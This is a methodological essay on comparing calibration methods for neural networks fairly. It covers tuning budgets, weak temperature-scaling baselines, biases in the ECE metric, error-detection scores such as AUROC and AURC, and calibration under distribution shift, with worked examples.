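### One configuration for all, or each method at its best

Researchers disagree about what equal treatment means. Some train every method with the same configuration. Others give every method the same number of tuning trials and compare the best configuration of each.

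Using a shared configuration takes little compute, changes only the loss, and gives the researcher no chance to tune the new method harder than the others. It also matches how many people would use a new loss: they would add it to existing code and change nothing else. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for optimizers, has a track based on this idea. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) explains that each entrant submits one fixed configuration for all nine tasks, because searches often take too much compute for large training jobs.

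A shared configuration favors the loss it was developed for, whether that is cross-entropy in an old recipe or the researcher's new loss. The same setting can also need very different values for different methods. In Wen and colleagues' study, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

A simple test is a "new" loss that is just cross-entropy multiplied by a constant c. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one step of gradient descent changes the weights w by

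−η(c · gradient + λw) = −(cη)(gradient + (λ/c)w)

This is ordinary cross-entropy with learning rate cη and weight decay λ/c. The two losses define the same method, so a sound comparison should show no difference between them. The table gives invented NLLs after temperature scaling for c = ¼, without weight decay.

| Learning rate | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
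| Cross-entropy times ¼ | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The "new" loss is worse by 0.06 when both losses use a learning rate of 0.1, but better by 0.11 when both use 0.4. They tie, at 0.80, only when the learning rate is tuned separately for each loss.

Equal searches can also fail if their range is too narrow. If both cover only the rates from 0.025 to 0.1, cross-entropy again wins by 0.06. The "new" loss does best at the edge of this range, which is a warning sign, so the researcher should extend the range and search again. Choi and colleagues checked for this in all their experiments.

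Losses often differ in the size of their gradients, though they are rarely exact multiples of each other. Focal loss has much smaller gradients than cross-entropy on easy examples, so a learning rate that suits cross-entropy may not suit focal loss. Adam divides by the gradient's size, so multiplying the loss by a constant has almost no effect. When all methods share one configuration, the method that performs best can therefore depend on the optimizer.

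Searching separately for each method's settings with the same number of trials does not necessarily give every method equal effort. Decades of experience have narrowed the sensible ranges for cross-entropy, while the search for a new loss may start with wide ones. The same trials also have to cover more dimensions if a loss has two additional settings. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes such a comparison fair.

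One answer is to count the search range as part of the method, as *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) does. A method then gets credit if good settings are easy to find within its range. Likewise, in AlgoPerf's other track, described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), each entrant supplies a search range, and the organizers run the same modest number of trials for everyone.

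Papers usually claim that one loss is better for someone willing to tune, and separate searches for each loss test that claim. A shared configuration shows what happens when someone swaps the loss and leaves everything else alone. Each loss should therefore get at least its own learning rate, and its own weight decay if the budget allows. With 16 trials per loss, the researcher could spend all of the baseline's trials on those two settings and divide the new loss's trials among the same two settings and the strength of the loss.

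All the searches should use the same validation criterion, as Horowitz and Gal's did for NeSCal. If the final comparison takes place after temperature scaling, the criterion should be the NLL after scaling, as it should be for choosing the epoch.

### The post-hoc baseline needs care too

A careless temperature fit weakens a baseline just as a bad learning rate does. *Socrates Loss* also reports results after temperature scaling, and some of them are hard to explain. The table gives test ECE in percent.

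| Data set and network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Socrates loss | Socrates loss, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.09 | 4.67 | 4.39 | 8.32 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 2.49 | 6.91 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 7.28 | 2.26 | 0.81 | 7.34 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 13.17 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 9.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 10.17 | 2.90 | 2.86 | 7.19 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 16.42 | 1.83 | 4.10 | 10.12 |
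| CIFAR-100, pretrained transformer | 1.49 | 7.60 | 5.30 | 11.66 |

Cross-entropy with temperature scaling beats unscaled Socrates loss in three of seven settings and comes close in two more. But scaling raised the ECE of Socrates loss in all seven, by 3.9 to 6.5 percentage points. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues say this is because temperature scaling was designed for overconfident networks. However, a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence, as it did for Sharma's brain-scan networks, and a temperature of 1 would have left the ECE unchanged. Fitting the temperature by NLL can raise ECE somewhat, but such large and consistent increases suggest a problem with the fitting.

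The accuracies are also a problem. The pretrained transformer with cross-entropy had an accuracy of 71.0% before scaling and 74.5% after it. Temperature scaling cannot change a single network's predicted classes, so the two figures must come from different networks or different images.

Object detection is a clearer case of weak post-hoc baselines. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence. Several papers had reported that train-time methods calibrate detectors better than temperature scaling does. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024), found three faults in those comparisons.

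The usual evaluation kept only boxes with a confidence above 0.30. Cal-DETR, the strongest train-time method, had the lowest calibration error at that threshold, but temperature scaling had a lower error at every other threshold Kuzucu and colleagues tried.

Researchers had also fitted the post-hoc calibrators on images from a different data set than the one they tested on. To measure the effect, Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps stated confidence to observed quality with a curve that never decreases. They scored it by detection ECE, which compares confidence with the share of boxes that are correct. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the uncorrected detector had an error of 12.8% and Cal-DETR had 8.7%. Isotonic regression raised the uncorrected detector's error to 14.2% when fitted on the other data set and lowered it to 1.3% when fitted on held-out COCO images.

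The third fault was in how the baseline was trained. For Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, researchers had copied the 50 epochs used for COCO, although COCO has about 40 times as many training images. With that schedule, the ordinary detector had an error of 13.8% and Cal-DETR had 8.4%. When both were trained for four times as many epochs with larger images, the errors fell to 2.9% and 4.0%, and the ordinary detector was also more accurate.

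Kuzucu and colleagues then built better post-hoc baselines. They fitted a separate calibrator for each class, using Platt scaling or isotonic regression, and left out low-confidence boxes that a user would never see. They also adopted a stricter error measure that compares confidence with how well each box overlaps the object. The table gives this error in percent.

| Calibration method | COCO | Cityscapes |
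|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Cal-DETR | 11.6 | 21.3 |
| Temperature scaling, one T for all classes | 12.5 | 20.9 |
| Temperature scaling, per class and without low-confidence boxes | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 9.0 |

Carefully designed post-hoc calibration cut the detectors' calibration error by more than half on Cityscapes and by about 40% on COCO. A single temperature barely helped, even when fitted on the right images, so anyone who tried only that would have concluded that post-hoc calibration does not work for detectors.

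Isotonic regression lost its advantage on one set of images that differed strongly from the training data. Its error there was 17.2%, compared with 16.4% for the uncorrected detector and 16.3% for the best train-time method. On foggy versions of the street scenes, it kept a large advantage, with an error of 10.0% compared with 20.0% for Cal-DETR.

These comparisons apply the new calibrators to the ordinary detector but not to the detectors with train-time calibration. They show that a good post-hoc calibrator beats train-time calibration alone, but not whether adding isotonic regression to Cal-DETR would work even better.

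## Metrics that mislead even in a matched comparison

Researchers can give every method the same data, recipe, tuning budget and calibrator and still misidentify the best one if they compare the results by the wrong score. The score that most often causes this mistake is ECE. Scores for how well a network's confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones have a different weakness.

### ECE depends on the bins

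Errors in opposite directions can cancel within an ECE bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose 100 predictions at 88% confidence are right 98% of the time, and another 100 at 92% confidence are right 82% of the time. With the usual fifteen bins, all 200 fall into the bin from 86.7% to 93.3%. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 90%, so they add nothing to the ECE, although each group is off by 10 points. With thirty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, and the ECE includes both errors.

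Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each bin, which makes each bin's measured accuracy noisier. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap between accuracy and confidence, so chance deviations in different bins add up, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a positive ECE. For a bin of m predictions with true accuracy p, the gap that arises by chance averages roughly 0.8 · √(p(1 − p)/m).

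This bias differs between models, even between two perfectly calibrated classifiers that are both 80% accurate. If one gives every prediction 80% confidence, all its predictions share a bin, and its ECE on 1,000 test examples averages about 1.0%. If the other spreads its predictions evenly over the top six of the fifteen bins, from about 63% to 97% confidence, its confidences are far more informative about which predictions to trust, but its ECE averages about 2.3%. With 10,000 test examples, the two figures fall to 0.3% and 0.7%. This difference is still large compared with the ECE gaps between training losses after temperature scaling, which are often below one percentage point.

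*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of a squared version of ECE becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test examples. It cites a recommendation to scale the number of bins with the cube root of the number of examples, so eight times as many examples would justify twice as many bins.

It is hard to measure how often these errors change a ranking, because a real classifier's true calibration error is unknown. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore built test sets with a known true error. They took the predictions of eight models on each of 22 two-class tabular data sets, used a separate model to estimate the true probability behind each prediction, and drew new labels from those estimates. ECE with fifteen equal-width bins was too high in 88% of the trials. Choosing the model with the lowest ECE found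 the best-calibrated of the eight 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. With equal numbers of predictions in each bin, ECE was too high less often (75%), but choosing by it found the best-calibrated model only 41% of the time.

The same paper notes that a bias shared by all models doesn't change their order, and equal-width ECE ranked 85% of all pairs correctly. The paper's own estimator measures how much a flexible correction, fitted on other examples, would improve the predictions. It overestimated the error in only 27% of the trials but identified the best-calibrated model in just 32%, so a less biased estimator is not necessarily better for comparing models. The median true error in this benchmark was 1.2 percentage points. Networks often have errors about that small after temperature scaling, so ranking them by ECE is likely to be just as unreliable.

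Ashukha and colleagues found the problem with a more elaborate measure, which covers the probabilities of all classes, leaves out very small ones and puts an equal number in each bin. When they applied it to ensembles on CIFAR-100, each at its best temperature, the ranking of the ensembles changed with the number of bins and the cutoff for small probabilities.

### A near-perfect ECE without any information

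Even with better binning, confidence can be uninformative and still have a low ECE. Chidambaram and Ge demonstrate this with a deliberately useless method called mean replacement recalibration, which replaces the confidence of every prediction with the trained classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

If a classifier gives every prediction the same confidence h, the accuracy among predictions with that confidence is its overall accuracy on new data, a. The calibration error is therefore |a − h|, which is zero when h = a. In practice, h comes from a finite sample, so a small error remains.

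Chidambaram and Ge tried this on a vision transformer, using 10,000 ImageNet images for calibration and 40,000 for testing. To compute NLL and the Brier score, they split the remaining probability, 1 − h, equally among the other 999 classes. All figures in the table are multiplied by 100.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
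| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

A paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would make mean replacement look far better than temperature scaling. Adding an adaptive version of ECE or a version that uses smoothing instead of bins would not have helped, because mean replacement also scored 0.18 on both. Chidambaram and Ge name several influential papers that relied on accuracy and ECE-like measures alone, including the 2019 paper that prompted the study of Mixup for calibration. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work confirmed.

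Both proper scores expose the trick, though the jump in NLL exaggerates the harm done by the constant confidence. The figure follows directly from the accuracy:

−0.8514 · ln 0.8514 − 0.1486 · ln(0.1486/999) = 1.447

About 1.03 of this NLL comes from dividing the leftover probability evenly among 999 classes, most of which the network had assigned almost no probability. A version that kept the network's own proportions among those classes could get a lower NLL. Users still couldn't use it to decide which predictions to review, because every prediction would have the same confidence.

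A loss that narrows the range of confidences, as label smoothing does, partly has the same effect as mean replacement, which nobody would propose as a serious method.

Methods with nearly the same ECE can differ greatly in how well their uncertainty identifies errors. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, compared two ways of averaging several predictions from a network that marks blood vessels in retinal images: Monte Carlo dropout and averaging over flipped and rotated copies of the image. Their ECEs were 0.038 and 0.037. But disagreement among the individual predictions, which ECE does not measure, detected wrongly labelled pixels with an AUROC of 0.722 for dropout and 0.881 for the flipped and rotated copies.

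### More accurate models can look better calibrated

A difference in accuracy can also produce a difference in ECE. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, start from a model that states the same confidence q for every answer and gets a share a of them right. Then

ECE = |a − q| and Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

where this Brier score compares the confidence with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two models always state 90%, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 80%. Their ECEs are 20% and 10%, and their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.17. The second model expresses doubt no better than the first and just gets more answers right. If both models were underconfident, extra accuracy would make the ECE worse instead.

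Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in open-weight language models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, comparing small models with large ones and "thinking" modes, which reason before answering, with non-thinking ones. They used five sets of questions and measured confidence in three ways: asking the model for a number, taking the probability it assigns to its answer being true, and counting how often repeated answers agree. A larger advantage in accuracy went with a larger advantage in ECE, where lower is better (correlation −0.67, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45).

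They then repeated the comparisons with three controls for accuracy:

- **Shared outcomes.** They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of them.
- **Equal accuracy.** They reweighted the better model's answers until its weighted accuracy matched the other's.
- **Shared answers.** They had both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of each model's own.

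When small models were compared with large ones, the controls reversed between 0% and 53% of the rankings, depending on the control, the score and how confidence was obtained. When thinking modes were compared with non-thinking modes, the highest rate was 65%. Of 120 rankings by ECE, only 28% held under all three controls, but all three reversed the same ranking in just 10%. Rankings were most stable on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, where half of them held.

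These results show that accuracy strongly affects ECE rankings, but the controlled scores are hard to interpret as measures of calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of questions and always has 80% confidence. To match a second model that is right on 60%, the reweighting gives each of the first model's correct answers a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of 2. Its weighted accuracy falls to 60% while its confidence stays at 80%, so its ECE rises from zero to 20%. If the second model always has 65% confidence, its ECE is 5%, and it now looks better calibrated than the first. Keeping only shared outcomes causes a similar distortion because it selects questions based on how the models answered them. Although a reversal is good evidence that accuracy influenced the original ranking, it is therefore poor evidence that the less accurate model is better calibrated.

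When researchers compare training losses, fitting a temperature to each network removes much of the problem, because it usually brings the network's average confidence close to its accuracy. The networks also tend to differ less in accuracy than small and large language models do. Reporting accuracy and a proper score next to ECE lets readers check how much of the problem remains.

### Each model makes its own errors

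Many papers also report a score, usually AUROC, for how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. Ashukha and colleagues argue that such scores are not comparable between models. AUROC measures how well confidence performs on a separate classification task, which is to tell whether each prediction is right. The correct answers to that task depend on which inputs the model gets wrong, so two models are scored on different tasks.

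In an invented example, a baseline and a new network classify the same 1,000 images.

| | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 700 right | 100 right, 100 wrong | 100 wrong |
| New network | 800 right | 100 right, 100 wrong | – |

The new network corrects half of the baseline's errors and makes no new ones. Its AUROC is nevertheless lower, at 0.944 against the baseline's 0.969, because the errors it corrects were the easiest to detect and the remaining ones are harder.

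Ashukha and colleagues prefer to reject the same share of inputs with every model and compare accuracy on the rest. Plotting this accuracy for every share gives an accuracy–rejection curve. In the invented example, after the least confident 10% of inputs are rejected, the error rate on the rest is about 11.1% for the baseline and 5.6% for the new network. With 20% rejected, the error rates are 6.3% and zero.

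When classifiers reject low-confidence inputs, the comparison has to fix the share of inputs rejected rather than the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 90%, an overconfident network keeps more predictions than a less confident one, so the result again depends on temperature.

Hu's six content-moderation models are a real example. When the texts on which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was least confident, half of the total, went to a human, the model's error rate on the other half was 4.4%, compared with 13.6% on all texts. Across the six models, the benefit of handing over texts depended on how well confidence ranked errors below correct answers, and did not track accuracy or ECE.

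Researchers often reduce such a curve to one number, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) defines AURC as the error rate among the most confident predictions, averaged over every fraction of predictions a user might keep. A variant, E-AURC, subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same errors.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a dispute over which metric to use. Some researchers recommend AUROC because the area under the accuracy-coverage curve favors models that are more accurate to begin with. Others object that a higher AUROC need not mean higher accuracy on the predictions a user keeps. A newer proposed metric gives less weight to cases where the user keeps very few predictions.

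The right metric depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two finished networks benefits from extra accuracy, so accuracy at the planned rejection rate is the right measure. If a paper claims that its loss improves the confidence itself, extra accuracy confounds the comparison. AUROC and E-AURC are useful alongside accuracy in that case, especially when the networks make nearly the same errors. AUROC can also be compared across models when the task is to detect inputs from outside the training distribution, because the correct answers are the same for every model.

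### Calibration methods that make errors harder to find

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested whether better-calibrated networks are also better at flagging their own errors in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one recipe and three runs each. They compared cross-entropy with Mixup, label smoothing, focal loss, an L1 penalty, and CS-KD, which penalizes differences between the predictions for images of the same class. The table shows AUROC and AURC (as an average error rate) for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet on CIFAR-100.

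| Training method | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, AURC | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.908 | 0.99% | 0.878 | 5.20% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 1.51% | 0.875 | 5.05% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 2.45% | 0.868 | 5.83% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 1.07% | 0.869 | 5.45% |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 1.80% | 0.870 | 5.83% |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 1.42% | 0.862 | 6.16% |

Mixup and focal loss improved calibration. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Mixup lowered the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. But in all eight combinations of architecture and data set, all five methods had a lower AUROC than cross-entropy. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as focal loss's 0.001 in the table, but label smoothing's drop of 0.09 is far larger than the variation between runs. Cross-entropy also had the higher AUROC with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, at 0.859 compared with 0.848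 to 0.857 for Mixup, label smoothing and focal loss.

The calibration methods look better on AURC, but their AURC was still worse than cross-entropy's in 36 of the 40 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions were Mixup on CIFAR-100. In the WideResNet column, Mixup has a lower (worse) AUROC than cross-entropy but also a lower (better) AURC. The gap between AURC and E-AURC depends only on the error rate, and here it implies that Mixup cut the network's error rate from about 20% to 18.6%. Mixup therefore lowered the error averaged over rejection rates, even though its confidence was slightly worse at separating errors from correct predictions.

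Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to lowering confidence on all predictions, which makes the confidence scores of right and wrong ones overlap more. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why such networks are hard to recalibrate. The results for label smoothing agree with those of Xia and colleagues. The case against focal loss is weaker, because the declines it caused here were mostly small and Sumit and colleagues found a gain. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, reports that many methods for detecting inputs from unknown classes also made ordinary errors harder to find.

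Calibration and error detection can improve together. Zhu and colleagues combined weight averaging with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains against small disturbances of the weights. Both are meant to find weights at which small changes hardly affect the loss. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the combination cut the ECE to 0.50% and raised the AUROC to 0.938.

In one case from the same experiments, ECE alone would have led to the wrong choice. Averaging the weights of the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 raised its ECE slightly, from 7.19% to 7.61%, but also raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.892 and improved the Brier score from 0.297 to 0.276.

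### Temperature can change the order of confidences

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which inputs a user would reject, because the scaled confidence depends on how the remaining probability is divided as well as on the original confidence. Papers often state that it cannot, on the grounds that it preserves the order of confidences. Hu says this about content moderation, where it is true because there are only two classes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing function of the confidence preserves the order, but temperature scaling with three or more classes is not a function of the confidence alone.

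The order of the classes within one input stays the same, but the order of confidences between inputs can change:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 19, 0) | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| (1.7, 0, 0) | 0.732 | 0.539 |

At T = 1, a user who could keep only one of these predictions would keep the second, by a hair. At T = 2, the user would clearly keep the first. To see why, write the confidence as Rabanser and Papernot do:

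confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ rⱼ^(1/T))

where the sum runs over all classes except the top one, and rⱼ is the probability of class j divided by that of the top class at T = 1. The first input has one serious rival class, with a ratio of 0.368. The second has two weaker ones, with ratios of 0.183 each, so the sums are almost equal at T = 1. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of each ratio. The sums become 0.607 and 0.855, because square roots raise small ratios by a larger factor. With two classes, each sum has a single term, and the order can never change.

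Changing the temperature can reverse the order of two confidences even when they are not almost equal at the start. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, the logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3) give confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3.

Experiments suggest that temperature scaling has little effect on how well confidence ranks predictions. On CIFAR-100, it clearly improved the ECE of three networks but left their E-AURC largely unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on validation data slightly lowered AUROC, and that even one chosen on the test set gave a negligible gain. These results are better evidence than Rabanser and Papernot's argument that swaps are rare because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. That argument is incomplete because a pair can stay swapped at every temperature beyond such a point, so the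 number of swaps depends on how many pairs cross between T = 1 and the fitted temperature.

Small changes can still matter when two methods are nearly tied. In *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020), scaling changed the order of class probabilities between inputs, and the method used these changes to produce smaller sets of candidate classes. Researchers should therefore fit each network's temperature before computing rejection curves and AUROC, and recheck accuracy at the planned rejection rate if they measured it at T = 1.

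## When uncalibrated outputs should be compared

Fitting a temperature for each method requires labelled examples held out from training. Some users have none, and others would rather train on them. A temperature fitted on in-distribution data may also worsen calibration under distribution shift, and many networks are deployed without temperature scaling. In these cases, the scores at T = 1 may matter more than the scores after scaling.

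### Training on the calibration data

Labels are especially scarce in medical segmentation, where a specialist has to outline each organ or tumor by hand. A segmentation network gives every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan a probability for each class. Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, proposed a penalty that calibrates these probabilities during training. For each scan and class, the penalty sorts the voxels into 20 bins by predicted probability and computes the average calibration error:

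ACE = (1/M) Σₘ |oₘ − eₘ|

where M is the number of bins, eₘ is the average predicted probability in bin m, and oₘ is the share of its voxels that belong to the class. ACE counts all bins equally, so the many easy background voxels don't drown out the uncertain ones at the edge of a tumor, as they do in ECE. In the hard version of the penalty, each voxel counts toward one bin. In the soft version, most voxels count partly toward two neighboring bins.

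The table shows ACE averaged over the test scans. The baseline has the same architecture and training but no calibration penalty.

| Data set | Scans for training / validation | Baseline | Baseline with fitted T | Hard penalty | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (heart) | 90 / 10 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.073 |
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 216 / 24 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.087 |
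| BraTS (brain tumors) | 1,000 / 51 | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.102 |
| KiTS (kidney tumors) | 352 / 39 | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.109 |

Barfoot and colleagues acknowledge that temperature scaling did about as well as the hard penalty. The soft penalty's ACE was 6% to 28% lower than temperature scaling's, but it made the outlines slightly less accurate on three of the four data sets.

Barfoot and colleagues still see several advantages in calibrating during training, most importantly that a hospital can train on every scan it has. On ACDC, adding the ten validation scans would give the network 11% more training data, which could improve the outlines as well as the probabilities.

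The experiment doesn't test this advantage. Every method, with or without a penalty, trained on the same 90 scans and used the other ten to choose which epoch's network to keep. A hospital that sets scans aside to choose an epoch can also fit a temperature on them, without giving up more data. Likewise, a developer who tunes the strength of a loss on validation data can fit a temperature on that same data.

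Another advantage on their list is that users can combine the penalty with post-hoc calibration. But a hospital that trains on all its scans has none left for fitting a temperature in the usual way. The combination is also untested, because only the baseline was temperature-scaled.

They also note that a network can learn to correct its confidence differently in different parts of an image, which a single temperature can't do. This may explain some of the soft penalty's lead. The scoring may also contribute, since the penalty directly lowers a version of ACE, while the temperature was fitted to minimize cross-entropy. The temperature may also not have reached its best value. Barfoot and colleagues fitted it in a single pass over the validation set, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so getting from T =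 1 to T = 1.5 would take about 500 steps.

### What an equal data budget requires

A fair comparison gives every method the same labeled examples, but each method may use them differently. A model whose loss needs no held-out data may therefore train on the examples that the baseline sets aside to fit its temperature. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra training data, the researcher also has to train a model with that loss on the baseline's smaller training set.

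The new loss should get extra training data only if it can really be trained without a validation set. Its developers could set its strength and the number of epochs in advance using other data sets, or choose both on a trial split and then retrain on all the data.

The baseline can also train on all the labelled data if the developer uses cross-validation to fit the temperature. The developer divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, each on four of the parts. Each network computes logits for its held-out part, and the developer fits one temperature to all the logits. The developer then trains a sixth network on all the data and gives it that temperature. This requires five extra training runs, and the temperature may be slightly off because the final network is trained on more data than the other five.

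Holding back fewer labels is often simpler. By the p/(2m) approximation, a temperature fitted on 500 images raises NLL by only about 0.001 over the best possible temperature. On CIFAR-100, 500 images are 1% of the training set, compared with the 10% usually held back. Scans are harder because neighboring voxels tend to share the same errors, so the millions of voxels in ten scans carry far less information than millions of independent voxels would. The objection is therefore strongest for data sets with few patients.

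Someone who downloads a network may have no labels for fitting a temperature. The developer had labels and could have fitted one before releasing the network, but that temperature may not suit the user's data.

### EUA-Cal and its baselines

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, describe a method that sets a temperature of its own without held-out data. They noticed that a network's ECE often reaches its minimum early in training and then climbs, while accuracy improves only a little. Their method, EUA-Cal, freezes a copy of the early network and uses it to restrain later training:

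loss = cross-entropy + α · KL(early ‖ current) + β · KL(prototype ‖ current)

Both KL terms are averages over the training examples. The first keeps the current predictions close to those of the early network. The second keeps them close to "prototype" predictions, which depend on how similar an example's early features are to the average features of each class. Dividing these similarities by a number τ, which works like a temperature, and then applying a softmax turns them into probabilities. Xie and colleagues choose the τ that minimizes the NLL of the prototype predictions on the training data.

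The method still uses held-out labels, because Xie and colleagues used a validation set to choose the epoch for the frozen copy. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they held out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and chose epoch 60 of 200.

With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, EUA-Cal had an ECE of 1.28%, compared with 9.19% for cross-entropy, and accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.7%. The comparison includes eleven other calibration methods but no cross-entropy network with a fitted temperature. In Horowitz and Gal's experiments, which used a different training recipe, fitting a temperature reduced such a network's ECE to 1.61%. EUA-Cal's real advantage in ECE could therefore be much smaller than the published one.

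Fitting the baselines' temperature on training data, as is done for τ, would leave them overconfident. EUA-Cal largely avoids this problem because τ applies to the early network, which has memorized less of the training data.

The baselines should instead get a temperature fitted on the 5,000 validation images, since EUA-Cal used those images to choose its epoch. EUA-Cal should get a fitted temperature too. It may also be fairer to train the baselines for longer. The algorithm, as Xie and colleagues describe it, trains the network for 60 epochs to produce the frozen copy and then for another 200, while the ordinary schedule has 200 in total.

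A fitted temperature would also help test their explanation that the early network's predictions reflect which examples are uncertain and that later training erases this information. When they froze a late copy instead of an early one, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 6.24%. That fits the explanation, but a late network is also more confident about everything. Scaling the late copy's predictions before using them as targets could show whether the early copy has better information or is only less confident.

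### A temperature fitted on the wrong data

A temperature fitted on clear photographs corrects a network's average confidence on clear photographs, but blurred ones may need a different correction. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made this objection widely known in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities. They also tested a model that predicts ad clicks, using Criteo data, after replacing some of its input categories with random ones. The table shows the median ECE in percent over the altered versions of each data set.

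| Data set | Plain network | Plain network with fitted T | Dropout at test time | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Criteo | 9.7 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling works well for small changes in the data but falls behind ensembles and similar methods as the changes grow. On the distorted images, a temperature fitted on clean data reduced the plain network's median ECE by 61% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet. Temperature scaling worsened calibration only on Criteo. These results are more favorable than later papers often imply when they cite the study for the claim that post-hoc calibration fails on changed data.

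Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling as a separate method and did not apply it to the ensembles or dropout networks. Their study therefore compares scaling one network with averaging ten, but does not show how scaled ensembles would have performed. A temperature fitted on clean data may help one method and hurt another. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that a temperature fitted on ImageNet worsened a single ResNet on distorted images but helped ensembles of more than three networks.

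Xie and colleagues note, citing a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, that post-hoc methods do poorly on changed data. They tested EUA-Cal on distorted CIFAR-10 images, where temperature scaling had helped in the 2019 study. They also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy science questions and tested it on harder ones, where its ECE was 9.3% with EUA-Cal and 18.3% with cross-entropy. Without a temperature-scaled baseline, we can't tell how much of this gap a temperature fitted on the easy questions would have closed.

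### Two errors that cancel

Comparing raw outputs can also mislead when the test data differs from the training data. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Most networks became more overconfident as the images moved further from the training data. A network that is underconfident on clean images can therefore look better calibrated on distorted ones, because the added overconfidence offsets its original underconfidence.

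In an invented example with two classes, networks A and B differ only in the size of their logits. Both correctly classify 85% of clean photographs and 68% of blurred ones, and each gives all photographs of the same kind the same confidence.

| | Confidence, clean | Confidence, blurred | ECE, clean | ECE, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.1% | 68.3% | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| B | 88.9% | 78.9% | 3.9% | 10.9% |
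| Either one, scaled on clean photographs | 85.0% | 75.0% | 0 | 7.0% |

At T = 1, A seems to handle blur far better than B. After scaling, with a temperature of 0.7 for A and 1.2 for B, the two networks give the same outputs. A looked better because its confidence was too low in general, which made it about right for blurred photographs, and not because it had learned more about blur than B.

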